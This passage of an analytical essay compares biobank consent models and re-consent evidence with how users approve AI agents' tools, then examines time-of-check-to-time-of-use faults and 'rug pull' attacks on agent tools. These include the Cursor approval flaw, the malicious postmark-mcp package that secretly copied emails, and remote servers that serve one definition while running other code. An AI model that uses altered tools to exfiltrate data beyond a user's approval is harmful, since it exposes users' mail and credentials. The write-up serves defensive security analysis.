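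A defender of dynamic consent can reply that neither Kaye and colleagues nor Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues insist on the rule that Bruns and Winkler attack. Both groups say that donors may give broad consent through a dynamic platform, and Bruns and Winkler accept that the software can be useful. But their criticism has some basis, since Kaye and colleagues also call broad consent inadequate for "meaningfully informed consent".

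The Melvin example would also count against Melvin's right to refuse to join the biobank at all. He could have refused on a whim or out of prejudice, and the biobank would have had to accept his refusal. Bruns and Winkler concede that the account of autonomy they draw on, from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, raises a problem for informed consent in general. At most, their example shows that a biobank needn't offer Melvin a choice between the two studies. If it does offer the choice and he rejects study B, he hasn't permitted study B to use his data, however poor his reasons. Likewise, if the owner of a mailbox tells an email assistant not to send a message, the assistant may not send it, even if the owner's reason is silly.

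Keeping donors informed also has a weakness if they can only respond by withdrawing completely. A donor who objects to one study in a hundred must then accept it or withdraw from all of them. In *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues propose "dynamic broad consent". People give broad consent once, and an app then regularly tells them about finished and planned studies. They can withdraw from everything or only from particular studies. If they do nothing, their broad consent continues.

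The proposal followed interviews with 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations. Many of them favoured broad consent at first, but then criticised its long duration and the lack of a stated research aim. One suggested renewing consent every five years. The interviewees didn't agree on a single alternative, and the researchers haven't tested their proposal. But it combines the low workload of broad consent with letting participants refuse a single study. It also avoids treating silence as a new permission, provided the studies stay within the scope of the original consent. Bruns and Winkler agree that a study outside that scope usually requires re-consent.

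### Meta-consent and its critics

In *Meta consent* (2015), the ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm question whether patients can give valid broad consent during treatment, when patient and doctor are both likely to be thinking about the illness. A permission prompt that interrupts someone's task has a similar weakness. Under meta-consent, people state their preferences for different kinds of data and research. They can change these preferences at any time and are regularly reminded to review them. Ploug and Holm hope people will get fewer requests and so consent out of habit less often.

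Ploug and Holm (2017) tested meta-consent with a smartphone app in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*. Of the 1,000 Danish adults they invited, 221 completed it. Of these, 62.0% wanted to be asked each time about private commercial research, compared with 29.9% for public research. So at least three in ten wanted different rules for the two, which neither broad nor study-specific consent would give them. The percentages are uncertain because so few people took part, and those who did were slightly better educated than average. The app recorded how easy people found the choices to understand, but didn't test whether they had understood them.

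In *The biobank consent debate* (2019), Manson denies that biobanks have any duty to satisfy donors' preferences about how they give consent. Donors might also want a free laptop, but that wouldn't oblige a biobank to give them one. Suppose you agree to lend a friend your camera if they contact you before using it in the rain. Your friend would wrong you by taking the camera and ignoring the condition, but not by borrowing someone else's camera because they dislike the condition. Manson thinks a biobank may similarly offer one acceptable form of consent and look for donors willing to give it. In his view, researchers must enable people to decide about an act that would otherwise breach their rights, but have no general duty to promote people's autonomy.

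Manson also expects meta-consent to be expensive, though he admits he has no reliable figures. Even if most donors chose broad consent, the biobank would need a system for contacting the others, recording every change of preference and dealing with people who never reply. Ploug and Holm reply, in a paper also called *The biobank consent debate* (2019), that his account of the costs is incomplete and that his analogy misrepresents how biobank research works. Manson still holds, in *The case against meta-consent* (2019), that biobanks may offer meta-consent but do nothing wrong if they don't.

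For AI agents, the more important part of this dispute is what Ploug and Holm call the "expiry problem". They argue in *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research* (2020) that changes in methods, purposes, types of data and governance undermine broad consent over time, and that a national meta-consent platform would solve this. But the categories people choose from can go out of date too. Mikkelsen and colleagues imagine a donor who permits cancer research on the assumption that it won't involve cloning human tissue. Cloning later becomes an important technique in the field, and the biobank uses her samples in research she opposes because it recorded the category she chose but not her reason.

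Claude Code's allow, ask and deny rules already work much like meta-consent and share this fault. A rule that allows a mail tool doesn't record the owner's reason for allowing it, for example that the tool couldn't send anything. Wiertz and Boldt note that donors can avoid badly drawn categories by choosing to decide on each study, but this brings back the workload meta-consent was supposed to reduce. Manson's objection about cost is weaker for agents, because the software already stores people's preferences and the user is often present to answer. Another question mainly takes up the user's attention.

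### Where agents differ from biobanks

Wiertz and Boldt conclude that no model of consent is best in all circumstances. They argue that consent can be less specific when data protection, safeguards and accountability are stronger. Their principle was developed for health research, but it is a sensible way to test whether the case for broad consent extends to agents.

According to Hofmann's *Broadening consent* (2009), supporters of broad consent usually point to its high benefit, respect for autonomy, consistency with current practice and low risk. An agent can save people a lot of work, and lasting permissions are current practice in software, but low risk is harder to establish. An email assistant that only reads and sorts has mostly informational risks, which depend largely on how the company behind it handles data. Mikkelsen and colleagues' argument therefore applies fairly well to reading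 but badly to sending and paying. The harm there depends on which message goes to whom, or on which bill the assistant pays, and the owner can learn little about those risks from the company's policies.

Biobanks also have outside reviewers. Ethics board approval of each study is becoming common in biobank governance, according to *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* (2026), a study from Nigeria. Someone using an agent at home usually has no such reviewer, so the supplier judges whether its own new feature fits the old approval. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode isn't independent either, because Anthropic provides both the classifier and the agent. The administrator who reviews changes to a ChatGPT workspace's tools is closer to an ethics board, because they don't work for the tool's supplier, but they see only changes to the tool definitions.

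An ethics board normally deals with researchers who identify themselves and describe what they intend to do. A tool's supplier, however, may be dishonest, or an attacker may take over its systems and alter the tool. Bruns and Winkler's proposal to keep people informed depends on an honest source of information. If the only notice of a change comes from the supplier, a dishonest or compromised supplier can leave out the change that matters.

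Notice also works better when people have time to act on it. A biobank can announce a planned study and let donors object before it starts, whereas an agent may use a changed tool within seconds. If a donor withdraws, the biobank can stop using the sample in future studies, but a mailbox owner who withdraws an agent's approval can't recall a message that a client has already read.

The reasons for sparing people repeated questions are also weaker for agents. A donor's refusal may hold back research that could help future patients, but when the owner of a mailbox refuses to let an assistant send mail, usually only the owner loses. The assistant is there to do the owner's work, so the owner is more like the customer in the sandwich shop than the passenger on the plane. Sheehan and colleagues' argument about authority therefore gives little support to a supplier setting the terms for a personal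 assistant, and more to an employer setting the terms on which staff use an agent with the company's own accounts.

### Conditions for a broad approval of an agent

None of this rules out broad approval of an agent, but such an approval would have to meet stricter conditions than a biobank's.

The approval would have to specify which kinds of action it permits and which it excludes. "Help with my email" is close to blanket consent, while "read, label and file messages, and draft replies, but never send them" is specific enough for a reviewer to apply. The approval should also record its purpose and any important assumptions, so that a reviewer can recognise a case like the donor's objection to cloning. Where possible, the agent's access should match the wording. If an assistant's mailbox access doesn't include sending, it can't start sending mail just because its supplier has edited the tool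 definition.

Someone independent of the supplier would have to check each change against that scope before it takes effect. In a company, this could be an administrator. For a home user, it could be the maker of the application that runs the agent, as long as that maker didn't also make the tool. If nobody can do this, Wiertz and Boldt's principle favours a narrower approval.

The person would need to hear about changes in time to object, from a source that the supplier doesn't control. The application could compare the old and new tool definitions and report the differences, but it would need other evidence to detect changes in behaviour. The person wouldn't have to respond to a notice about a change that falls within the scope of the approval. Mikkelsen and colleagues treat consent as valid only if participants continue to be informed, and a broad approval of an agent should likewise lapse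 if the checks or the notices stop.

People would also need to be able to withdraw approval for one of the agent's abilities without losing the others, as in dynamic broad consent. Withdrawal should take effect immediately and remove the agent's access, not just change the prompt settings.

Actions that could do serious harm and that the person can't undo should need separate approval, unless a firm limit keeps the possible loss small. For instance, a person might reasonably let an agent pay a known supplier up to a fixed monthly amount, but not let it pay whatever bills arrive by email.

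The January approval specified what the email assistant could do, but no independent reviewer checked the supplier's June change and nobody told the owner about it. The owner could instead have agreed in January to let the assistant "answer routine messages from existing clients", with independent checks, advance notice of changes and a way to turn off sending. That approval could have covered the June reply if the reply was routine and revealed nothing confidential. The payment would still have needed separate approval.

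## What happened when research participants were asked again

Long-running studies sometimes change in ways that even a broad consent doesn't cover, and researchers then have to go back to people who joined years earlier. Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015), in *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, looked for reports of what happened when they did. They had planned a systematic review but found too few comparable studies, so they describe individual cases, mostly from Britain and the United States. Unlike surveys about hypothetical biobanks, these cases show what people did when researchers asked them about a real change.

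### Which changes called for a new consent

Wallace and colleagues found that official guidance on asking participants for consent again rarely went into detail. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, for example, told researchers to ask again whenever a study's terms or methods changed materially, and from time to time in any long study.

Academic and clinical commentators were more specific. They generally thought that researchers could make minor changes in procedure without asking participants again, as long as the changes added no risk or concern for them. Changes that might need re-consent included a new genetic component, research on an unrelated disease, a move to sequencing whole genomes, and research on controversial topics such as violent behaviour. Wider data sharing might also need it, especially if researchers in other countries could use the database.

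Agreement was strongest on adding genetics to a study that had none. Genetic data can identify a person and reveal facts about relatives who never consented. Opinions were divided on the other changes. Some commentators thought researchers could sequence whole genomes without asking again if the original form had described similar genetic research. Steinsbekk, who defends broad consent, saw no ethical difference between research on diabetes, cancer and heart disease, as long as the aims fitted the framework people had agreed to.

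### What people answered

The cases that Wallace and colleagues collected include several of the changes that commentators took most seriously.

| Study | What researchers wanted to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Changes in Thought (ACT), US | Put participants' data in a federal genetic database | 1,159 of 1,340 agreed, 152 declined and 29 were ineligible |
| Cognitive Function and Ageing Study, UK | Continue with uses that the first consent had not explained well | 197 of 224 agreed, or someone agreed for them |
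| Prostate cancer project, UK | Extend "cancer" research to "disease" research | 77 of 79 agreed at one site and 269 of 313 at another |
| MONICA, an international heart disease project | Use stored blood for genetic research | 93% agreed to academic research and 91% to commercial research |
| HUNT, a Norwegian health survey | Use stored blood for genetic research | 1.9% of 61,426 withdrew |

In most of these exercises, about nine in ten people agreed. Wallace and colleagues suggest that professionals may worry about dangers that don't trouble participants, or that participants may need protection from dangers they don't recognise. They also wonder whether asking persuades people, so that some of those who agreed would have objected if the researchers had gone ahead without asking. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

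### What silence counted as

The HUNT result measures something different from the others in the table, although it appears to show the most enthusiasm. HUNT researchers Holmen, Kjelsaas and colleagues (2004) explain in *Befolkningens holdninger til genetisk epidemiologi illustrert ved spørsmål om fornyet samtykke* that when HUNT began collecting blood in 1995, Norway's data inspectorate insisted on a form in which HUNT promised to ask participants again before any use in medical research. HUNT complained, and about a year later the inspectorate accepted a form that required only its own approval and an ethics committee's. By then some 33,000 people had signed the first version.

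In April 2002 the researchers wrote to everyone who had given blood as an adult and was still alive. The letter and its brochure explained that the samples might now be used for genetic research. Only people who objected had to respond, by sending back a slip or getting in touch, and 1,187 people withdrew. The other 98% did not object, but some of them may never have opened the letter, so we can't conclude that they all agreed.

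Holmen and colleagues did it this way because everyone had actively consented once, and they thought many people would throw away a form asking for a permission they believed they had already given. They also posted all the letters at the same time and sought press coverage, so that anyone who was unsure could talk it over with family or neighbours. These reasons are fairly good for people who had signed the second form, but weaker for the 33,000 whom HUNT had promised to ask. The European guidance described earlier would not count their silence as consent.

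The procedure also checked for mistakes only among people who withdrew. When the researchers wrote to confirm each withdrawal, 45 people replied that they had misunderstood and wanted to stay in. The researchers did not ask the people who had done nothing whether they had meant to leave.

In the MONICA exercise, by contrast, people who did not respond were dropped from the study. Wallace and colleagues report that the study had lost 13% of its members by the end, mainly through non-response or refusal. Holmen and colleagues cite what appears to be the same exercise, in Umeå, Sweden, where people had to return a signed form and only 2.2% refused. If it is the same, most of the people MONICA lost had not refused.

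Cote, Harrison and colleagues (2014), in *Re-contacting participants for inclusion in the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP)*, give a much fuller account of who stays silent and why. They wanted to put data from three finished lung cancer studies in Detroit into the same federal database that ACT used. Some participants hadn't heard from the researchers for ten years. Of the 1,833 people they tried to reach:

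- 42.3% gave written consent;
- 37.0% could not be found;
- 13.7% told an interviewer that they would return the form, but never did;
- 5.3% refused;
- 1.6% were too ill to respond.

The agreement rate was 42%, or 89% counting only people who gave a final answer. The people who promised a form and never sent it are the hardest to classify. Cote and colleagues suspect that some of them were "soft" refusals, people who didn't want to take part but preferred not to say so. The refusal rate among people who gave any sort of answer would be about 31% if all of them were soft refusals and about 9% if none were.

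Non-response also differed by race, with the researchers failing to reach 44% of Black participants and 28% of white participants. The two groups consented at similar rates once reached, so treating non-response as refusal would have removed a larger share of Black participants from the data for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. Hundreds of people who had never heard the question would have been included if non-response had counted as consent. In nearly half of the call notes that recorded any conversation, participants had forgotten the study. The exercise cost roughly $48 for each person the researchers tried to contact, and ACT's cost about $50.

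### What people do when they can change their minds

Defenders of dynamic consent expect people who have an ongoing way to revise their choices to use it. The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS), in northern Italy, has offered one since 2011. Its participants give broad consent to research in a few areas of health. They also make separate choices about matters such as data sharing, what happens to their samples if they die, and whether they want to hear about their own results. They can change these choices online or by telephone.

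*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that 22 of the 13,393 participants, or about one in 600, changed their consent choices between 2011 and 2018. Most often, they changed their choice about whether to be told of findings relevant to their health. Only nine changes concerned data sharing. The median change came 18 days after the original consent, so many of these look like second thoughts about the first decision, though one came more than five years later.

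Still, in a 2014 survey, CHRIS participants valued being able to change their choices. Mascalzoni and colleagues expect more of them to do so as the study grows and shares more data. The first round of follow-up visits didn't begin until 2019, so the count covers a period when participants had relatively little new to react to.

In a much smaller Australian pilot, Haas, Madelli and colleagues offered a web application called CTRL to people in a study of inherited heart conditions, and 91 of about 600 registered (*Evaluation of CTRL*, 2023). Of these, 58 asked to be told every time their data went to a new research project. The team had emailed such notices to 50 of them, five of them twice, and none logged back in, either to change a choice or to stop the notices.

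Haas and colleagues take this as evidence that the notices didn't cause consent fatigue. But people who are tired of notices may well ignore them, and fifty people who deleted the email unread would produce the same result as fifty who read it and were content. The sample is also small, and its members had chosen to register.

A later study used an adapted version of CTRL on a far larger scale. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,212 people who had genetic screening as couples. All of them could answer ten optional questions about future uses of their data, but only 23.5% did. The rest gave broad consent on another page.

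How the software presented the questions greatly affected how many people answered them. Most people enrolled through a portal where they had to open a separate page marked as optional, and about 23% of them answered. Another 86 people used software that showed the questions as a step in enrolment, and 87% of them answered, although the page still described the questions as optional. Haas and colleagues conclude that the majority's broad consent may not have been an active preference.

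Of the portal users who had answered, 6.7% later changed at least one answer, a far higher proportion than in CHRIS. Three-fifths of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, probably in the same sitting. Later changes tended to follow messages from the study, which seem to have reminded people that they had a choice to review. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people revised their choices, and 43 did so after an email warned that the portal was about to close. Only one person made changes after news of two large data breaches at Australian companies in 2022.

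### Whether preferences stay the same

A survey of donors to a large DNA biobank, which Mascalzoni and colleagues cite in support of dynamic consent, suggests that many people can change their minds even when hardly anyone changes a setting. On joining, the donors had said whether their next of kin could have access to their samples after their death. The survey repeated the question, and 1,164 donors completed it, a response rate of 72%. Forty per cent of them gave an answer inconsistent with their first one.

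The biobank survey asked every donor the question a second time, whereas the CHRIS figure of 22 includes only people who had changed their minds, remembered that they could change their recorded choice, and took the trouble to do so. Many other CHRIS participants may have a recorded choice that no longer matches what they would say today.

The 40% needs some caution too, because the question was an unusual one. Donors were asked what relatives may do with a donor's blood sample after the donor dies, and some may have answered differently on two occasions without having a settled view on either. The figure is also weak evidence of how donors' views on research uses change.

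Of the donors whose answers differed, 94% had first restricted access and were now comfortable with wider access. So the old answers were mostly too strict, and following them would have denied samples to relatives the donor was now willing to share them with. An outdated permission is more serious than an outdated restriction, because someone may rely on it to do something the person no longer accepts. At most about 28 donors in this survey had become more restrictive, but that is reassuring only if many had been permissive at first.

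People also change their minds about how they want to be asked. In *Cancer patient perceptions on the ethical and legal issues related to biobanking*, 45 patients completed two surveys about whether they preferred one-time consent, a menu of options or a new request for each project. Twenty changed their answers, with a slight shift towards one-time consent. This is a difficulty for meta-consent, which relies on that preference being stable enough to record.

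### Why people who agree still want to be asked

After the ACT exercise, researchers asked some participants what they thought of it. Ninety per cent said it was important that they had been asked, 67% rejected notification alone as an alternative, and 40% rejected an opt-out, the method HUNT had used. These opinions came only from people who had agreed to share their data, as Cote and colleagues point out, so the participants wanted to be asked even though they had no objection to sharing.

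Interviews with 24 members of the biobank Generation Scotland help to explain this. In *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* (2017), Dixon-Woods, Kocman and colleagues described to them eight ways an imaginary heart disease biobank might change. The interviewees saw taking part as a cooperative bargain with the researchers, and they wanted the researchers to renew it with them when a change seemed to break its terms. Some, for example, had no worries about a company using their samples but still expected a new request because the original consent had excluded companies.

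The interviewees judged each change partly by whether it went beyond what they had signed up for, and partly by the risk to themselves or to the biobank's reputation. Of the 24, 17 had concerns about the risk of checking participants against police records, while only four had such concerns about a study of diet and educational achievement. No change got the same response from everyone, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues doubt that a simple rule could predict which changes people will want to be asked about.

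A survey of British research volunteers suggests that people care about who uses their data as well as why. In *Evaluating the Consent Preferences of UK Research Volunteers*, 58% were happy for the same researcher to use their DNA in further work on the same disease without contacting them. That fell to 44% if the researcher moved to a different disease, and to 31% if a different researcher studied the original one. Changing the researcher made more difference than changing the disease, which is some reason not to dismiss replacing an AI agent's model as a technical detail.

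People who want to be asked about an important change may not want to be asked about everything. In an American survey that offered five methods of consent, 45% of respondents said being asked about every project was the worst, and 38% said blanket consent was, according to Live Science's *Most Americans Say They Would Donate Tissue to Research*. Wallace and colleagues cite a study of cancer patients in which 58% called re-consent a waste of time and money and 51.7% said it would make them feel respected and involved, so at least some patients must have held both views.

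Low refusal rates are compatible with a strong wish to be asked. A refusal rate estimates how often researchers would have been wrong to assume agreement. In ACT they would have been wrong about 152 people, whose data would have gone into a federal database against their wishes. The 1,159 who agreed could not consent on their behalf, and nobody could have identified the 152 without asking. The rate also helps researchers plan for how many participants they will lose.

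But a refusal rate doesn't show how the people who agreed would have felt if the researchers hadn't asked. It also comes only from people who had already volunteered once and whom the researchers could still find, so it may not apply to people with less reason to trust whoever is asking. Even if nine in ten mailbox owners would let an email assistant start sending replies, its supplier couldn't tell from that figure which owners would refuse, and it would learn nothing from an owner who never opened the notice.

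## The gap between checking a tool and using it

Someone has to notice a change before they can ask a mailbox owner about it. In research studies, the researchers who planned a change usually told participants about it, but a supplier can edit an AI agent's tool without telling anyone. Computer-security researchers have described a similar fault since the 1970s. In this fault, called time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU), software checks something, the thing changes, and the software then uses it as if it hadn't changed.

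### A name that comes to mean another file

In *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, Bishop and Dilger (1996) define the fault as a program checking that an object has some characteristic, then acting on the assumption that the object still has it when it doesn't.

Their main example comes from the Unix operating system, where some programs run with an administrator's rights even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program has to save data in a file the user names. It shouldn't write to a file the user couldn't change without its help, so it first asks the operating system whether the user may write to the file, using a request called `access`. If the answer is yes, it opens the file with a second request, `open`. Both requests identify the file by its name. If the user makes that name point to the system's password file between the two requests, the program opens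 the password file, although it checked a harmless one. Several versions of the terminal program xterm had this fault.

The check gave the correct answer for the file that had the name at the time. The programmer wrongly assumed that the name would keep referring to the same file, a mistake Bishop and Dilger call a binding flaw. Many saved approvals of agents depend on the same assumption. For example, a Claude Code rule for a mail tool matches the tool's name, so it still applies after the supplier changes what the name refers to.

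An attacker can exploit a binding flaw only if there is an interval between the check and the use, and someone untrustworthy can change what the name refers to during that interval. The same Unix program is safe if it works in a directory that only trusted people can alter. A one-time approval always creates an interval, often of several months, so the risk depends mostly on who can change the tool in the meantime. A year-old approval may be safe if it covers a script that only the user can edit, but a tool on a supplier's server could change the day after the user approves it.

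These faults are hard to find in advance. Bishop and Dilger show that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program contains an exploitable one. Their prototype reported 24 possible cases in the mail program sendmail, and they kept five after checking them by hand.

### Why repeated checks may not help

One might expect a program to be safe if it checked often enough. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, prove that in the Unix case no sequence of checks is safe, given three assumptions:

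- The program can find out whether the user has permission only by way of the file's name.
- No request that checks permission also returns, in the same step, a fixed reference to the file.
- The attacker can always make a change at the right moment.

In the proof, the program makes some number of checks, mixed in any order with other operations. The attacker puts the harmless file under the name just before each check and the protected file there just after it, so every check finds the harmless file and every other operation finds the protected one. The program detects no inconsistency, and an extra check only requires the attacker to swap the files once more. Dean and Hu add that the argument applies wherever no single step can both check a thing and acquire it.

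Dean and Hu's theorem leaves open the possibility of fixing the fault by changing the operating system or by having the program give up its special rights before opening the file. They also proposed a remedy that drops the assumption of perfect timing. The program repeats the check and the opening *k* more times and confirms that it opened the same file each time. An attacker must then win at least 2*k* + 1 races. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p* to the power 2*k* + 1. With a one-in-ten chance per race and seven extra rounds, that is one in a thousand million million.

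A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) defeated the remedy in a reply with the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. Their attack beat the seven-round version in 92 of 100 trials on the FreeBSD operating system, 98 on Linux and 100 on Solaris. A well-prepared attacker could win nearly every race, so multiplying small probabilities had made the remedy look safer than it was.

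The supplier of a remote tool doesn't need to time a change to fall between the check and the call, because its server answers both the request for the tool's definition and the later call to the tool. A dishonest supplier can return the January definition every time a client asks for it and still run different code when the agent calls the tool. An application that compared definitions before every call would not detect the difference.

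### Three remedies, applied to approvals

Programmers have three standard ways of dealing with the fault, and each has a counterpart for approvals.

**One approach is to bind the check to the object instead of its name.** A Unix program can open a file and receive a file descriptor, which is a reference to the file itself that no other program can redirect. If the program then checks the file through the descriptor, it doesn't matter what happens to the name. The counterpart for approvals is pinning, which ties an approval to an exact version. Software usually does this with a fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string computed from a text or file. In practice, the fingerprint changes whenever any part of the original does. It is stricter than a file descriptor in one respect, because it stops matching if someone edits the file, while the descriptor still points to the same file.

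**The check and the use can be joined in one step.** Dean and Hu suggest an option that would make `open` apply the rights of the person who started the program, so that the operating system checks permission as it opens the file. Among approval prompts, "Allow once" comes closest to this, provided that the application passes the tool exactly the message and recipient the person has just seen. But the person still relies on the tool to do what its definition describes. Limited access protects better against a changed tool. If the mailbox provider has given the assistant a token that doesn't permit sending, the provider checks the token on each request and refuses to send anything, however the tool has changed.

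An application can fetch the tool's definition just before each call and compare it with the approved copy. This shortens the time between checking the tool and using it from months to a fraction of a second. It works well against careless or openly announced edits, but a supplier who controls the server can get round it, as described above.

### Gaps within a single task

The gap can also occur between two steps of the same task. Suppose the email assistant looks up a client's address and then sends a reply to it. If someone edits the contact in between, the reply goes to the wrong person, even though the owner approved the task a minute earlier.

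*Mind the Gap* (2025) is the first study of this fault in agents built on language models. Lilienthal and Hong started with AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated bank, chat, travel and office accounts, and kept the 66 realistic tasks that needed at least two tool calls. They checked each task by hand for an earlier call that read something and a later call that relied on it staying the same, and found a possible gap in 56 of the 66.

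They tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls recognised 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions, and 14% of those the agent itself produced.
- Fusing two calls into one tool, so that the model no longer stops to think between them, cut the average interval in the chat tasks from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

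With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the average interval fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08, a reduction of 95%. The second result is much stronger than the first, which amounts to about three runs if the percentages refer to the 66 tasks. Lilienthal and Hong also counted opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks, and the model they used is now old. Their monitor did badly because it assessed each pair of tools by their descriptions alone, while the two researchers had also considered the user's request, which can change whether the same pair of calls is risky.

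The gap between checking and acting is longer for agents that operate a web browser, because they look at a page and then spend several seconds choosing an action before they click. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on five real websites and nine pages they had built. Depending on the page, the layout changed, a price or other figure changed, or a one-time code expired while the agent was deciding. All ten agents failed on at least one of these kinds of change.

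Most of the agents click at a position on the screen, so if a pop-up appears there, they click the pop-up. Three agents select the button itself and avoided this mistake, but they failed like the rest when the button stayed in place and its meaning changed. In one test, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent sees a price of $500 and decides to buy, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks, so it clicks the right button and goes over the user's limit. Tying an action to the right object is therefore not always enough, and the same is true of approvals.

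Jiang and colleagues then added software that monitors the page while the agent is deciding and cancels the action if something relevant has changed. They tested it on a sample agent published by OpenAI that had failed in all 14 cases. With the monitor running, the agent failed in none of them, over ten runs of each. A written warning telling the agent to watch for changes had made no measurable difference. The monitor leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds, compared with around ten seconds of planning, and adds less than 0.05 seconds to each step. However, many pages change for harmless reasons, such as a refreshed advertisement, and the monitor can stop the agent for those changes too.

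One proposal for closing the remaining gap is for browsers to accept an action with a condition attached and carry it out only if the condition still holds. An approval could work the same way. If a bank enforced a $200 limit on an assistant's payments, nobody would need to check the amount beforehand.

### Tools changed after approval

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a malicious change to a tool that people have already approved. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines it as a supplier's change to what the tool does, which data it uses or which permissions it needs, without a new request for consent. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lists several forms. An attacker may replace the tool's description, send its calls to another server, change the code behind the same interface, or compromise software that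 the tool depends on. In the slowest form, a supplier makes a series of small changes, none of which would cause alarm by itself.

A rug pull has the same structure as the Unix fault. The person's approval is the check, and the agent's later call to the tool is the use. Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* and found that those on TOCTOU and those on threats to MCP don't cite each other. Rashidi traces both problems to the same cause: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever".

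MCP leaves it to each client to compare tool definitions for changes, so a person's protection depends on which application they use. A client can subscribe to notices of changes, and OpenAI's workspace snapshots compare definitions. Taken literally, *ChainWatch* (2026) goes too far in describing MCP clients as having no built-in way to detect a changed definition, as does *MCP-38* in adding that current clients don't alert users to one.

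The code editor Cursor once lacked this protection. Projects in Cursor can include a configuration file that gives each MCP server a name and a command for starting it. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry when it first found it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) discovered that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name alone (*CVE-2025-54136*). Anyone who could edit the project's shared files could later replace the command, and Cursor would run the new one without asking. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE rates the flaw as high in severity, at 7.2 out of 10, in its database entry *CVE-2025-54136* (2025).

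The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, told Cursor about the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a corrected version on 29 July. Cursor now ties approval to an entry's contents instead of its name, so it asks again after any change, even an added space. Charikov and colleagues demonstrated the flaw in their own tests and don't report any attacks on users. The new prompt covers only the text of the configuration. If an approved command starts a remote server, the server's behaviour can change without triggering the prompt.

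In September 2025, a rug pull reached users through a tool much like the one in the email assistant. The tool was `postmark-mcp`, a package on the public software library npm that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and describes the publisher as an impersonator who built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then began sending a secret copy of every email to an outside server. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, also dates the malicious code from that version.

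Koi, the security company that discovered the change, found that the publisher had only added one line of code. The tool kept its name and still sent the emails people asked it to send. Those people had approved sending, but hardly any of them could have understood that to include sending a copy to a stranger, so the copying was outside the scope of their approval.

Some details of the case are uncertain. Koi describes a tool that can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, all 15 clean versions appeared within about two days, and users had far less experience of the tool than one would assume from the version numbers. Koi's figure of about 300 affected organisations is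 a guess that assumes a fifth of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

A fix like Cursor's was not possible. The publisher deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept running. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

### Pinning the mail tool

Suppose the application that runs the email assistant had stored a fingerprint of the mail tool's definition with the owner's approval in January. When the supplier added sending to the definition, the fingerprint would no longer have matched. The application could then have treated the edited tool like a new one, which the January approval wouldn't have covered, and blocked it until the owner had seen the change. The assistant then wouldn't have sent the June reply based on the January approval.

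Now suppose that the supplier leaves the definition alone and changes the code. Whether pinning helps depends on where the code runs.

| Change to the mail tool | Fingerprint of the definition | Fingerprint of the installed code |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds sending to the definition | Stops matching | Stops matching, if the tool runs on the owner's machine |
| Code on the owner's machine starts copying messages to a stranger | Still matches | Stops matching |
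| Code on a remote server starts copying messages to a stranger | Still matches | The owner has no code to compare |
| The supplier corrects a spelling mistake in the definition | Stops matching | Stops matching, if the tool runs on the owner's machine |

Version 1.0.16 of `postmark-mcp` belongs in the second row. By Koi's account, a fingerprint of the tool's definition would have matched before and after the change. Someone who had pinned the code of version 1.0.15 would have been safe. Nobody outside the supplier can pin a remote tool's code, because *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that users can't inspect the logic that produces a remote server's responses.

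Where the code runs also affects what the owner can do about an unwelcome change. An owner who has pinned a tool on their own machine can decline the update and keep using the January version, although they then miss any security repairs in the update. With a remote tool, the supplier decides what runs on the server, so the owner has to accept the new version or stop using the tool. Pinning a remote tool's definition gives the owner notice of a change but doesn't let them keep the version they approved.

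For remote tools, limits on access, such as a token that doesn't permit sending, matter more than fingerprints. But a server that can read messages can still store them or pass them on without using the token. Neither a fingerprint nor a restricted token prevents that, so the owner has to rely on the supplier's honesty or an outside audit.

### Signed and versioned definitions

A fingerprint can show that a tool's definition has changed, but not who changed it. Bhatt and colleagues propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), which would add signatures and version numbers to MCP.

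The supplier uses a private key to sign each tool's definition, including its name, description, inputs, version number and required permissions. An application uses the supplier's public key to confirm that the supplier issued the definition and that nobody has altered it since. When the user approves the tool, the application stores the version number, the permissions and a fingerprint of the definition. If a later definition has a new version number, the application asks the user to approve it. If the number is the same but the fingerprint is different, the application treats this as tampering and asks the user before the agent can use the tool.

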